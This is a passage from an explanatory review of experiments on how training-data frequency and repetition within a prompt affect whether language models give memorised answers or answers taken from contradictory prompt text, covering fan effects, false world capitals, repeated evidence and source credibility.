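With s = 0.1, a target scores 1 and a foil 0.2 at fan 1. At fan 12, the target scores 3.2 and the foil 2.4. Each extra fact about a name makes both true and false statements about it more familiar, and GPT-4.1's evidence moved in the same direction for both. Cao and colleagues interpret this as support for global matching over ACT-R.

The sizes of the increases fit less well. In the simplified version, targets and foils rise by the same amount, 2.2 in the example, but in GPT-4.1 the foils rose by 4.7 and the targets by only 1.7. Assuming that the log-odds follow proportional changes in the total could explain this difference, because the foil's total in the example grows twelvefold and the target's only about threefold, but that assumption is made after seeing the data. Cao and colleagues plan a better test, in which they will fit both theories to the individual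 trials and compare the fits.

### Fan and the length of the context

Fan may not explain the whole rise in false alarms. Accuracy also fell over the course of the test, which Cao and colleagues attribute to false alarms becoming more frequent as the context grew, while hits stayed near their ceiling. Higher fan levels also have more text, since fan 20 has twenty times as many facts as fan 1.

Even the false-alarm rate at fan 1 looks high. In the 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy was 0.991 on a list of 32 ordinary person-and-place facts, all with a fan of 1. GPT-4.1's accuracy was only 0.893 on the fan-1 probes of the larger experiment. Fan cannot explain this difference because it was 1 in both cases. The models and the names also differed, but the amount of material is a plausible cause, especially since accuracy fell in a separate experiment when the researchers lengthened a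 list from 32 facts to 40.

The best evidence that fan matters apart from length comes from the smaller lists. Cao and colleagues kept these at 32 facts and compared a list in which every name had a fan of 1 with one in which every name had a fan of 2. They measured sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from foils, as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that accepted everything equally often would score zero. Mean d′ was about 4.1 for the fan-1 list and 3.1 for the fan-2 list.

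Over the wider range, sensitivity rose between some fan levels, though it was lower at fan 20 than at its peak. The same was true of dₐ, a related measure that allows the variability of the evidence to differ between targets and foils. By contrast, *The Interference Gap* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found a steady decline in people, with d′ at 2.84, 2.21 and 1.67 for fans of 1, 2 and 4.

Part of the unevenness in d′ may come from its formula, because z changes quickly when the hit rate is near 1. An increase in hits from 0.970 to 0.988 adds almost 0.4 to d′, as much as cutting false alarms from 0.169 to about 0.09. With only 100 targets at fan 1, one more correct answer could raise d′ by nearly 0.2. The false-alarm rate and the foil log-odds are therefore better guides to the effect of fan here than a comparison of d′ between neighbouring levels.

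### Repeating a fact

Cao and colleagues took their 32-fact lists and showed one fact two or five times and the others once. Unlike a higher fan, this repetition did not noticeably harm recognition of the other facts.

Psychologists call this a test of list strength. Osth (2018), in *The list strength effect in source memory*, describes the question as whether strengthening one memory can make people forget others. In human recognition it generally doesn't, which is a problem for global matching models. *Tracking induced forgetting across both strong and weak memory representations* explains that many of these models predict that repetition harms memory for other items, because each copy adds to the contents of memory and makes the totals noisier.

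GPT-4.1's apparent preference for global matching would be less convincing if the model lacked an effect that the theory predicts, but repeating a single fact hardly tests for that effect. In the simplified version above, the copies can affect another probe only if it shares a name with the repeated fact. No other target does on the fan-1 list, and only two targets and a few foils do on the fan-2 list, out of 64 questions. Repeating half of the facts would be a much stronger test.

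Fan and prompt frequency rose together here, as they did in the 2024 study. Comparing a name in twenty different facts with a name in twenty copies of one fact would also separate the two variables.

Cash, Papesh and Harrison (2025), in *False Memories of Familiar Faces*, made this comparison in people. A hundred participants saw faces against background locations for two seconds each, did three minutes of arithmetic, and judged whether a face had appeared with a given location. The foils showed a studied face with a new location.

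| How the face appeared | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Three times with one location | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Once with each of three locations | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Once | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Showing a face three times with the same location did not reliably increase false alarms compared with showing it once, but showing it with three different locations did. But the simplest global matching account predicts equal false alarms for three copies of one fact and three different facts, because a foil gains 3s in both cases. People may make fewer false alarms after repetition because they remember the correct location well enough to rule out another. If GPT-4.1 also made fewer false alarms after repetition than after an equal number of different facts, that would suggest it does more than add up familiarity.

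Cash and colleagues also varied how well participants knew the faces before the experiment. When a face had appeared with three locations, the false-alarm rate was 0.28 for American celebrities and 0.16 for European actors whom the participants didn't know. So familiarity from outside the experiment added to the effect of fan. The GPT-4.1 test was designed with nonsense names, which rules out this comparison. A list that mixed them with famous names could show whether training frequency has a similar effect in a model.

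### Why the 2024 effect may have appeared only for absent items

Global matching could also explain why, in the 2024 study, fan and typicality lowered a model's confidence only about items missing from the list. Each extra sentence about a nurse would make a false statement about the nurse more familiar, so the model would be less sure that the statement is absent. When a statement is on the list, the same familiarity supports the correct answer, so confidence in "present" should not fall. This is an interpretation, since neither experiment was designed to test it.

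The explanation also covers the birds if similarity counts as a partial match, because a missing robin would then have a higher total than a missing penguin. In a second experiment, Link and colleagues showed that similarity of meaning can act like fan in people. They used related names, such as "admiral" and "colonel", instead of repeating one. Participants became slower and slightly less accurate on targets, but their accuracy on foils again hardly changed, the reverse of what happened in the language models.

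One of the 2024 results doesn't fit. Extra familiarity should have made SOLAR less confident that a person was absent from a crowded place, but it made SOLAR more confident.

Roberts and colleagues expected higher fan to lower confidence in present items too, once lists were long enough. Global matching predicts that confidence in those items will keep rising. GPT-4.1's target log-odds did rise, but it still recognized almost all present items, so the lists were probably too short to decide between the two predictions.

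## World capitals contradicted in the prompt

The GPT-4.1 experiment used nonsense names, so the model had nothing to remember from training. With capital cities, a model has usually learned the answer already, and the prompt can contradict it. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital, making Warsaw the memorised answer and London the prompt answer.

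### 62,992 false statements

Each prompt began with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London," followed by the question "What is the capital of Poland?" Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries and territories, plus six alternative names, with the capitals of other countries, which made 62,992 prompts. They checked whether the sentence the model wrote in reply contained the true capital or the one given in the prompt.

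The false capital occurs once in every prompt, so its prompt frequency stays fixed while training frequency varies. Yu and colleagues could measure training frequency directly because they worked mainly with Pythia, a family of models whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. They searched its 210 million documents for every country and city, and counted the documents that mention a country together with a city. They sorted the prompts into ten groups of about 6,300, from the rarest names to the most common.

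The more often a country occurred in the Pile, the more often the models gave the memorised answer. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital if it was a common one, such as Beijing, than if it was a rare one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Both patterns appeared across the Pythia and GPT-2 models and were clearer in the larger ones. For GPT-2, whose training data are not public, the researchers used the Pile counts as an approximation.

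The result for the false capital is surprising because, if common words were simply easier to produce, Beijing should replace Warsaw more easily than Palikir does. A likely reason is that the model has also learned that Beijing is the capital of China, so the false statement contradicts two well-learned facts instead of one. Prompt answers also became rarer as the false capital occurred more often alongside its own country. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because famous capitals are common both on their own and alongside their countries. Common cities that are not capitals, such as Sydney or Istanbul, would make a better test.

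The researchers paired the cities with all the countries, so rare cities did not appear mostly with rare countries, and the two effects can be told apart. Both are still only correlations, like other results based on corpus counts.

The country effect is also ambiguous in another way. Ignoring lucky guesses,

P(memorised answer) = P(known) × P(memorised answer | known),

where "known" means that the model can name the capital when nothing contradicts it. A higher training frequency could raise either factor. If a model never learned the capital of some small territory, it has nothing to set against the prompt, and its prompt answer says little about how it settles a conflict. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes a similar capitals test that avoids this problem by keeping only the questions a model answers correctly from memory. Yu and colleagues kept all the questions,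 so their trend may partly show which capitals the models had learned.

Pythia-1.4B gave the memorised answer to 43% of the prompts and the prompt answer to 26%. Almost a third of its answers contained neither city, and in 77% of these the model just repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". This could distort the scoring when a country's name includes its capital's, because a reply that only repeats "Guinea-Bissau" contains the right answer, "Bissau".

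### Larger models

Yu and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights and found that larger ones gave more memorised answers. The increase appeared first for the countries most common in the training data, then for rarer ones as the models grew.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) found a much steeper change in Meta's Llama 3 models. They contradicted the capital of each of 30 countries in 29 ways. The share of answers that followed the prompt fell from 47.7% in the 1B model (one billion weights) to 7.6% in the 3B model and 0.46% in the 8B model.

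The same models behaved very differently when asked who had won an Olympic event. Even the 8B model gave the prompt's answer 76.7% of the time, and the 1B model always did. Bae and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of Olympic results in training data. This is plausible, but they did not count how often either kind of fact appears there. A false gold medallist is also easier to believe than London as the capital of Poland, which may explain some of the difference.

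### Thirty-one models

A replication from September 2026 extended the capitals test to 31 models with between 0.12 and 32 billion weights. It covered seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models, eleven from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and nine from Mistral's Ministral-3 family. It also used five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or founded a company, from a dataset that Li, Chen and Tong compiled in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025).

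The training data for most of these models is secret, so the team replaced corpus counts with scores from wordfreq, a Python package that estimates how common words are. Its PyPI page defines the score as the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words, so a word that scores 3 appears once per million words and one that scores 6 appears once per thousand. The country names in the dataset average 3.58, or about four occurrences per million words, and their capitals average 2.67, or about one per two million.

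A model counted as showing a country-frequency effect if the rank correlation between a country's frequency and its share of memorised answers was at least 0.3, and the share was at least five percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions. The table gives the share of memorised answers for some models from each group.

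| | Rarest tenth of countries | Commonest tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5.3% | 1.9% | 0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 18.2% | 80.2% | 0.51 |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 8.6% | 41.3% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct-14B | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

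The criterion is sensible but can miss an effect. Ministral-3 Instruct-14B counts as flat, although its share rises by 31 points, because almost all of the rise occurs among the rarest countries. In the other nine groups, the share is between 80 and 99%, in no particular order.

The scoring may also add noise. Pythia-160M gave the memorised answer 0.0% of the time in the fifth group of countries, 12.1% in the sixth and 0.1% in the seventh, and the smallest GPT-2 model shows almost the same pattern. Frequency can hardly explain the rise in the sixth group. It could occur if a few countries in that group share a name with their capital, as Luxembourg does, because a model would then be counted as giving the memorised answer when it only repeated the country's name.

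The trend with size is less regular than the 2023 results suggested. Averaged over the ten groups, the share of memorised answers in Pythia rises from 3% at 160 million weights to 64% at 2.8 billion, the largest Pythia model Yu and colleagues tested. It then drops to 34% at 6.9 billion and recovers only to 44% at 12 billion. For questions about company headquarters, larger Pythia models tended to give fewer memorised answers. Across the 31 models, larger ones still tend to give more memorised answers, but size is not the only influence.

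### A second copy of the false statement

The replication team also varied prompt frequency, but only in Pythia. They put one, two, four or eight copies of the false statement before the question and measured how often the model preferred the false capital to the true one. With one copy, Pythia-12B preferred the false capital in 51% of prompts and Pythia-2.8B in 29%. With two copies, every Pythia model preferred it in 85 to 97% of prompts, and more copies made little difference.

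This is the closest to a direct comparison of training frequency and prompt frequency, because the same models answered the same questions about capitals in both tests. In Pythia-2.8B, the second copy reduced the share of memorised answers from 71% to 15% or less, a fall of at least 56 points. The difference between the most common and the rarest countries was 62 points. In Pythia-12B, the second copy reduced the share by between 34 and 49 points, while the difference between countries was 64 points.

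So adding a second copy of the sentence to the prompt had an effect of the same order as the difference between very common and very rare countries. China occurs 65 times as often as Luxembourg in OLMo-2's training corpus, and many places on the list are surely rarer than Luxembourg. A single mention in the prompt therefore has a far larger effect than a single mention in the training data. But over the natural range of country-name frequencies, training frequency moved Pythia-12B's answers at least as much as the second copy did, so prompt frequency does not always outweigh training frequency.

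Even this comparison is rough, partly because the two tests used different scoring. For country frequency, the team searched the model's written answer for the true capital, so a model could also name a third city or no city. For the copies, they compared only the probabilities of the two capitals, so every result counted as one or the other. The two methods agree closely on the share of memorised answers (a correlation of about 0.98) but less well on prompt answers (0.73), so memorised answers are the safer basis for comparison.

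The result on copies is also an average over countries, so it doesn't show whether a second copy overrides Warsaw as easily as the capital of Palau. If training frequency protects a memory, countries mentioned often in training should need more copies. Sorting the existing results by country would show whether they do.

A more basic problem is that the copies were identical and adjacent. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" and found that the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions made even sequences of random words highly probable. The effect was strongest between neighbouring tokens but also occurred between tokens further apart, so it could operate in the capitals test, where the question separates the statement from the answer.

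Yan and colleagues trace this tendency to repetition in ordinary text. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. A model that has learned this pattern will favour London after two mentions, whether or not it treats the second as further evidence. Two statements in different words, from different speakers, would come closer to testing whether it does.

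### Unrelated text and the word "not"

A second copy also makes the prompt longer, and extra text alone can change the answer. The replication team inserted 128 tokens of either biology prose or statements about other capitals between a single false statement and the question. In a separate test without extra text, they changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London." The table shows how often the model preferred the city named in the statement.

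| | One false statement | Followed by biology prose | Followed by other capitals | Changed to "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 96% | 93% | 70% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B | 84% | 70% | 52% | 68% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 29% | 93% | 41% | 9% |
| Pythia-12B | 51% | 62% | 31% | 9% |

In Pythia-2.8B, a passage about biology raised the share of prompt answers about as much as a second copy of the claim did. Nothing in the passage supports London, so the increase after a second copy is not, on its own, good evidence that this model responds to repeated claims. The evidence is stronger for Pythia-12B. A second copy raised the share by at least 34 points, while the biology passage raised it by 11 and the statements about other capitals lowered it by 20, so extra text in general does not explain the second copy's effect.

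The "not" condition helps distinguish copying a word from using a statement's meaning. Pythia-160M answered London just as often when the prompt stated that the capital is not London, so it was apparently copying the city regardless of the rest of the sentence. In Pythia-12B, adding "not" lowered the share of London answers from 51% to 9%, so its answers depend at least partly on what the statement means.

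With both "not" and the biology passage in the prompt, Pythia-2.8B preferred London in 64% of prompts, compared with 9% without the passage. The passage seems to make the model copy the city rather than accept the claim. The team did not report a test with two copies of the negated statement. If two denials that London is the capital also made the models answer London, that would show that repetition works through copying.

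Pythia-2.8B gave the false answer less often when the false statement came right before the question. Moving the biology passage in front of the statement reduced the share of answers taken from the prompt from 92.5 to 40.7%, so a tendency to copy the nearest sentence does not fully explain the results. Adding a Wikipedia article about the queried country, with the capital's name removed, had little influence on which city the model chose.

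The effect of unrelated prose was largely limited to Pythia. In the other families, the change in the share of prompt answers ranged from a 23-point increase in one Ministral-3 model to a 39-point decrease in another. By contrast, replacing the bare statement with a fluent paragraph of evidence for the false fact, taken from Li and colleagues' dataset, raised the share in all 31 models, by 21 points on average. In Qwen3-Base-8B, it rose from 39% to 97%. These paragraphs may mention the false answer more than once, so part of the increase could come from prompt frequency rather than the evidence.

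### Models without a country-frequency effect

Some of the largest Qwen3 models showed no effect of country frequency, but the reasons may differ. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer at most 2.4% of the time in any group of countries. With shares this close to zero, a difference between common and rare countries could exist without showing. The model had still memorised the capitals, since it preferred the true capital in 95% of prompts when the question was asked in the "of course" form.

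Qwen3-Base-14B is a stronger counterexample. Its share of memorised answers stayed between 21 and 32% in every group, well away from both zero and 100%, and was no higher for common countries than for rare ones. The smaller Qwen3-Base models all met the criterion for an effect.

The replication team offer two explanations. Qwen3's developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia's, which may be enough for it to learn even rare facts thoroughly. Frequency would then matter only for facts a model has not learned thoroughly. Alternatively, the wordfreq scores may not match how often the names occurred in Qwen3's training data.

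A poor match is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same scores correlate at 0.58 to 0.72 with memorised answers in the four smaller Qwen3-Base models, which had the same amount of training data. If the scores were badly wrong for Qwen3, the correlation should have been weak in those models too.

The idea that rare facts catch up has some support from research on a different kind of recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. They describe the accuracy of the references as

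q = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of weights in the model, S is the number of published works on the topic (a stand-in for its training frequency), and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The fitted constants are α, β and γ. For 16 of the models, size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation.

In this formula, a tenfold increase in topic frequency changes q by roughly βq(1 − q). The change is largest when q is 0.5 and about a fifth as large when q is 0.95. So once a model recalls nearly everything in an area, topic frequency makes little difference. Capitals are far easier to recall than scholarly references, and a 14-billion-weight model could plausibly have reached that point for capitals.

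But better storage would explain only one of the two changes between the 8B and 14B base models. For the rarest countries, the share of memorised answers rose from 8.6 to 25.3%, as expected if the larger model had learned more of their capitals. For the most common countries, it fell from 41.3 to 24.0%. The larger model has surely learned that Paris is the capital of France at least as well as the smaller one, so it must have followed the prompt more often despite having learned the answer. The effect of frequency and the general tendency to follow the prompt both changed, and the published figures do not separate them.

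A model with open training data could settle the question about wordfreq. Chan and colleagues tracked country counts in OLMo-2's training data up to each saved checkpoint. Running the capitals test at each checkpoint would show whether the frequency effect fades as the model sees more data, without using wordfreq as a stand-in for training counts.

### How the question is worded

The 95% figure for Qwen3-14B comes from a test of five question formats on all 31 models, using prompts with a single false statement and no extra text. Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised answer in the standard format, but did so 71% of the time in the "bare" format and 95% in the "of course" format. The largest difference between two formats was 90 points in Pythia-12B and 92 in Qwen3-Base-8B. GPT-2 was much less sensitive to the format, with differences of 7 to 16 points.

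These differences are often larger than the effect of a second copy or of the country's frequency. Pythia-12B follows a false statement half the time with only one way of asking, so it would be misleading to describe the model that way in general. If a format makes nearly all answers follow the false statement, or nearly none, it also leaves little room for common and rare countries to differ. Repeating the frequency analysis on Qwen3-14B in the bare format would be a simple way to check whether the standard format hid an effect of frequency.

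The wording of the false statement matters too. Bae and colleagues found that Llama 3 1B gave the prompt answer 47.7% of the time after a plain false statement, but only 4.3% of the time when the statement said that the city had recently become the capital or soon would. Attributing the claim to the country's president lowered the share to 16.8%. If the model weighed evidence sensibly, these wordings would raise the share, because a recent change or an official announcement is a good reason to doubt an old memory. With Olympic results, the same model always gave the prompt answer, whatever the wording.

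### Models trained to follow instructions

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it as a chatbot. This post-training often includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. The replication found no consistent change in how much models followed the prompt after instruction tuning.

Across the six kinds of fact, the post-trained Qwen3 models gave memorised answers 5 to 23 percentage points less often than their base versions. Ministral-3's instruction-tuned models gave them 13 to 28 points more often than their base versions, and the 3B model's increase for capitals alone was 56.5 points. Ministral-3's reasoning models, which normally write out intermediate steps before answering, mostly gave fewer memorised answers, and for capitals this was true at every size.

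Other studies also found differences between model families. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made models in three families more likely to reject a short false statement, and argues that this is a reasonable response to an unsupported claim. When the false information appeared in a coherent passage, the difference nearly vanished, and both base and tuned models followed it 88 to 100% of the time. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models were generally at least as likely to follow contradictory text as their tuned versions. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed with the prompt 18.1% more than its base version. This fits the replication's average for that model.

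The replication may not show how these models behave as chatbots. To treat all models alike, the team gave each one the same plain text, without the formatting that chatbots normally receive. They also limited written answers to ten tokens, too few for the reasoning models to reason. With a higher limit, a chatbot might point out that London is not the capital of Poland, but the scoring has no category for that response.

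Post-training may also change the effect of repetition. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) presents evidence that instruction tuning alters how models process repeated items. The test with several copies used only Pythia, which has had no post-training, so it is unknown whether a second copy would affect a chatbot's answer as strongly.

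## Repeated evidence and familiar entities in question answering

The capitals test uses short, fixed sentences and mostly one kind of fact. Both effects also appear across a much wider range of questions, but training frequency is a weaker predictor there than it was for capitals, and repetition affects some models far more than others.

Many of these experiments follow a design from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name, so that one passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They then calculated a memorisation ratio,

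M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ),

where pₒ is how often the model still gave the original answer and pₛ is how often it gave the substitute. In T5 models with between 60 million and 11 billion weights, the ratio rose with size. Models that the researchers had trained on news questions kept the original answer up to 75% of the time, compared with at most 20% for models trained on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions.

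### How far a prompt shifts an answer

The memorisation ratio registers the effect of a prompt only if the model's answer changes. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure how far the whole distribution of answers moves. Let q be a question about some entity, a a possible answer, and c a context, meaning a statement placed before the question. The persuasion score of the context is

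ψ(c, q) = Σₐ P(a | c, q) ln [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)],

where P(a | q) is the answer's probability averaged over all the contexts in the experiment. The score is zero if the distribution after this context matches that average, and it grows as the two move apart. The susceptibility score of the entity, for that question, is the average persuasion score over contexts:

χ(q) = Σ_c P(c) ψ(c, q).

Suppose two equally likely statements about an invented country each name a different city as its capital. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever city the statement names, each city's average probability is 0.5. Both statements then score 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, so the country's susceptibility is also 0.37.

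For Poland, suppose the model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.95 after a statement that names Warsaw and 0.75 after one that names London. London gets the rest in both cases. The average for Warsaw is 0.85, the two statements' scores are about 0.05 and 0.03, and Poland's susceptibility is only 0.04.

The two statements about Poland have similar scores even though they push the answer in opposite directions. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a targeted score, which measures movement towards a chosen answer. In its simplest form, the score is the answer's probability with the context minus its probability without it. If the model gave London a probability of 0.15 without any statement, the false statement would score +0.10 for London and the true one −0.10.

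Another weakness is that Du and colleagues calculated their scores from the first token of the answer, which may not distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi". *DYNAMICQA* (2024) proposes a persuasion score that compares whole answers instead.

### Real and invented entities

Du and colleagues wrote questions about 122 kinds of fact and applied each to 50 real and 50 invented entities. In Pythia-6.9B, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 kinds with open questions, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?", and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million weights, showed none.

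This comparison is between entities the model may have learned about in training and entities it cannot have learned about. To see whether the amount of training matters, the researchers counted how often an entity and its answer occurred within 50 words of each other in about a third of the Pile. Susceptibility scores tended to be lower for pairs that occurred together more often, but the rank correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. Common pairs rarely had high scores, but rare pairs had both high and low ones.

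The correlation may be weak partly because of how the score works. For each kind of fact, only six of the 600 contexts mentioned a given entity, yet all 600 counted equally towards that entity's susceptibility. The score therefore includes many cases in which a statement about one country changes the answer about another. A model that readily copied a city from an unrelated statement would seem highly susceptible, even if direct contradictions rarely changed its answers.

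As expected, statements that mentioned the entity were more persuasive than those that didn't for at least 95% of the open questions in every model. Adding "definitely" made a statement more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions. The researchers suspect that the word makes "Yes" more likely, in which case the model would be responding to an association between words rather than to the speaker's confidence.

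### One, two or three sentences of evidence

None of these contexts repeated a statement. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, studied repetition along with how firmly a model had learned the answer, which they call memory strength. They asked each model seven paraphrases of a question, grouped the answers that agreed, and calculated

S = Σᵢ (nᵢ/7) ln(nᵢ/7),

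where nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. Seven matching answers score 0, a split of six to one scores −0.41, and seven different answers score −1.95. The researchers' strongest category ran from −0.25 to 0, so it contained only questions on which all seven answers agreed. High training frequency probably makes answers more consistent, but a model can also give the same wrong answer seven times.

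The researchers then put a false answer in the prompt and had each model choose between the memorised answer, the prompt answer and "uncertain". Within each of the six models, the share of memorised answers rose with memory strength, but this relationship did not hold between models. Llama 3.2 3B had a weak memory on average but chose the memorised answer more often than any other model except GPT-4.

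The prompt gave the false answer in one, two or three sentences, which were either exact copies or paraphrases of one another. The table shows the percentage of memorised answers on Natural Questions.

| | One sentence | Two copies | Three copies | Two wordings | Three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.2 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT | 19.5 | 19.1 | 22.1 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
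| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.4 | 16.9 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In GPT-4, a second copy cut the number of memorised answers by more than half, and a third made little further difference. Pythia showed a similar pattern in the capitals test in *Memory vs. Context?*. But exact copies barely affected the Llama 2 models, which had little room to change because they rarely gave the memorised answer anyway. Exact copies also barely affected ChatGPT, even though it had plenty of room to change.

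Claude 3.5 also gave few memorised answers, but repeating the sentence once cut its "uncertain" answers from 42% to 16% and raised its prompt answers from 56% to 84%. A score based only on memorised answers would not capture most of this change.

Extra length is unlikely to explain the change in GPT-4's answers. With a three-sentence passage that supported the false answer with additional details, its share of memorised answers fell only from 49% to 40%, on a slightly smaller set of questions. A second copy of one short sentence had a much larger effect.

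Stating the false answer in different wordings usually reduced memorised answers more than repeating the same sentence, although both kinds of prompt contain the false answer about the same number of times. Prompt frequency alone therefore can't explain the results. This is clearest in ChatGPT, where three exact copies had no effect but three different wordings halved the memorised answers. In GPT-4, adding any second sentence produced most of the change, and varying the wording added only a little.

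Models may treat a paraphrase as further evidence, but a second wording also makes it more likely that some sentence closely matches the question or an answer choice. Presenting each paraphrase on its own would help to separate these explanations, since a single well-matched sentence might do as well as three.

The study also allows a rough comparison between the effects of training frequency and prompt frequency. With one sentence of evidence, GPT-4 gave the memorised answer to 50% of the Natural Questions items but only 13% of the PopQA items, many of which are about obscure subjects. This 37-point difference is close to the 30-point effect of a second copy of the evidence on Natural Questions. However, the researchers created the false answers differently for the two sets, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

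### Repeated text or additional sources

These models are from 2024 or earlier. Newer tests confirm that repetition matters, and one distinguishes the number of copies from the number of sources.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and other entities. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, most models preferred the government's version. The researchers then strengthened the social media version in three ways:

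- Two users each posted the same table, which shifted the models' preference towards it by an average of 34 percentage points.
- One user posted the table twice, which shifted it by 30 points.
- Two users shared a single copy of the table, which shifted it by only 6 points.

A claim deserves more weight when a second user makes it, but not when the same user posts it again. The models, however, responded mostly to the repetition of the text rather than to the change of user. This is good evidence that repetition can change an answer without adding any support for it. The second user's name in the heading may have been easy to overlook, but that doesn't explain why a second copy from the same user had such a large effect.

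Telling the models that repetition should not influence their choice reduced its effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Further training worked better. In Gemma 3 4B, combining training with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by 78 to 79%, including for kinds of source absent from the training examples. So the tendency to follow repeated text is not a fixed consequence of how transformers work.

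Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three contradictory answers in a document of up to 5,000 words and stated each one once, twice or five times. One question asked for the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country, with Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith as the possible answers. Repetition made an answer more likely in all eight open models. In the baseline arrangement, stating an answer five times instead of once multiplied its odds by 63 in Llama 3.1 8B but only by 2.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. In Qwen2.5-32B, five copies had a smaller effect than two, multiplying the odds by 8 rather than 10.5.

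Llama 3.1 8B also favoured some invented names over others. In the same baseline, its odds of choosing Zequarith were 0.08 times its odds of choosing Dralveth. Neither name has a meaningful training frequency, but the model's training still produced this preference. Experiments that use invented names to exclude the influence of training therefore need to rotate the names between conditions, as this one did.

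When each sentence adds a different opinion, the effect of quantity can be small. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B between one and ten film reviews and asked it to rate the film. Adding positive reviews raised the rating only slightly, and adding negative ones hardly lowered it further. The model may still have used the additional reviews, since if ten people all consider a film fairly good, their average opinion is also that it is fairly good.

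Repetition can also change how a model judges a claim when no factual question is asked. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed models a claim in five successive social media feeds and then asked them to rate its truth from 1 to 7. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated claims about one point higher than new ones, and Llama 3.1 8B rated them 0.1 points higher. GPT-5-nano's ratings did not change significantly.

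In Qwen, repetition raised ratings of the claim's importance even more than ratings of its truth, so the model may simply have rated familiar claims higher. The experiment also compared five appearances of the claim with none, but never tested a single appearance, so its results can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the first appearance.

### How often and how consistently a fact was stated

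Training data can mention a fact often but give conflicting versions of it. Suppose the data mentions two people's birthplaces 1,000 times each. The first person's is always Vienna, while the second's is Vienna in half the texts and Graz in the rest. Both facts have the same training frequency, but the data supports any single answer much less strongly for the second person.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses 450 PopQA questions to try to separate how often a model saw a fact from how consistently texts stated it. It uses monthly Wikipedia page views for the subject as a proxy for frequency, and the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry as a proxy for consistency, assuming that more edits mean less agreement. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.002).

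The test used five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt contained only a false statement and the question, most models followed the statement almost every time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. Popularity mattered more when the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation. The table shows how often the model then switched to the false answer.

| | Least popular third | Most popular third |
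|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 43% |

Asking for an answer first activates the model's memory and also puts the model's own answer into the prompt. Each answer then has some support in the text, so the model no longer has to rely on its weights to produce the memorised one. As in the capitals test, the effect may also partly reflect which facts the models knew. They answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained no false statement, and the main analysis did not control for this.

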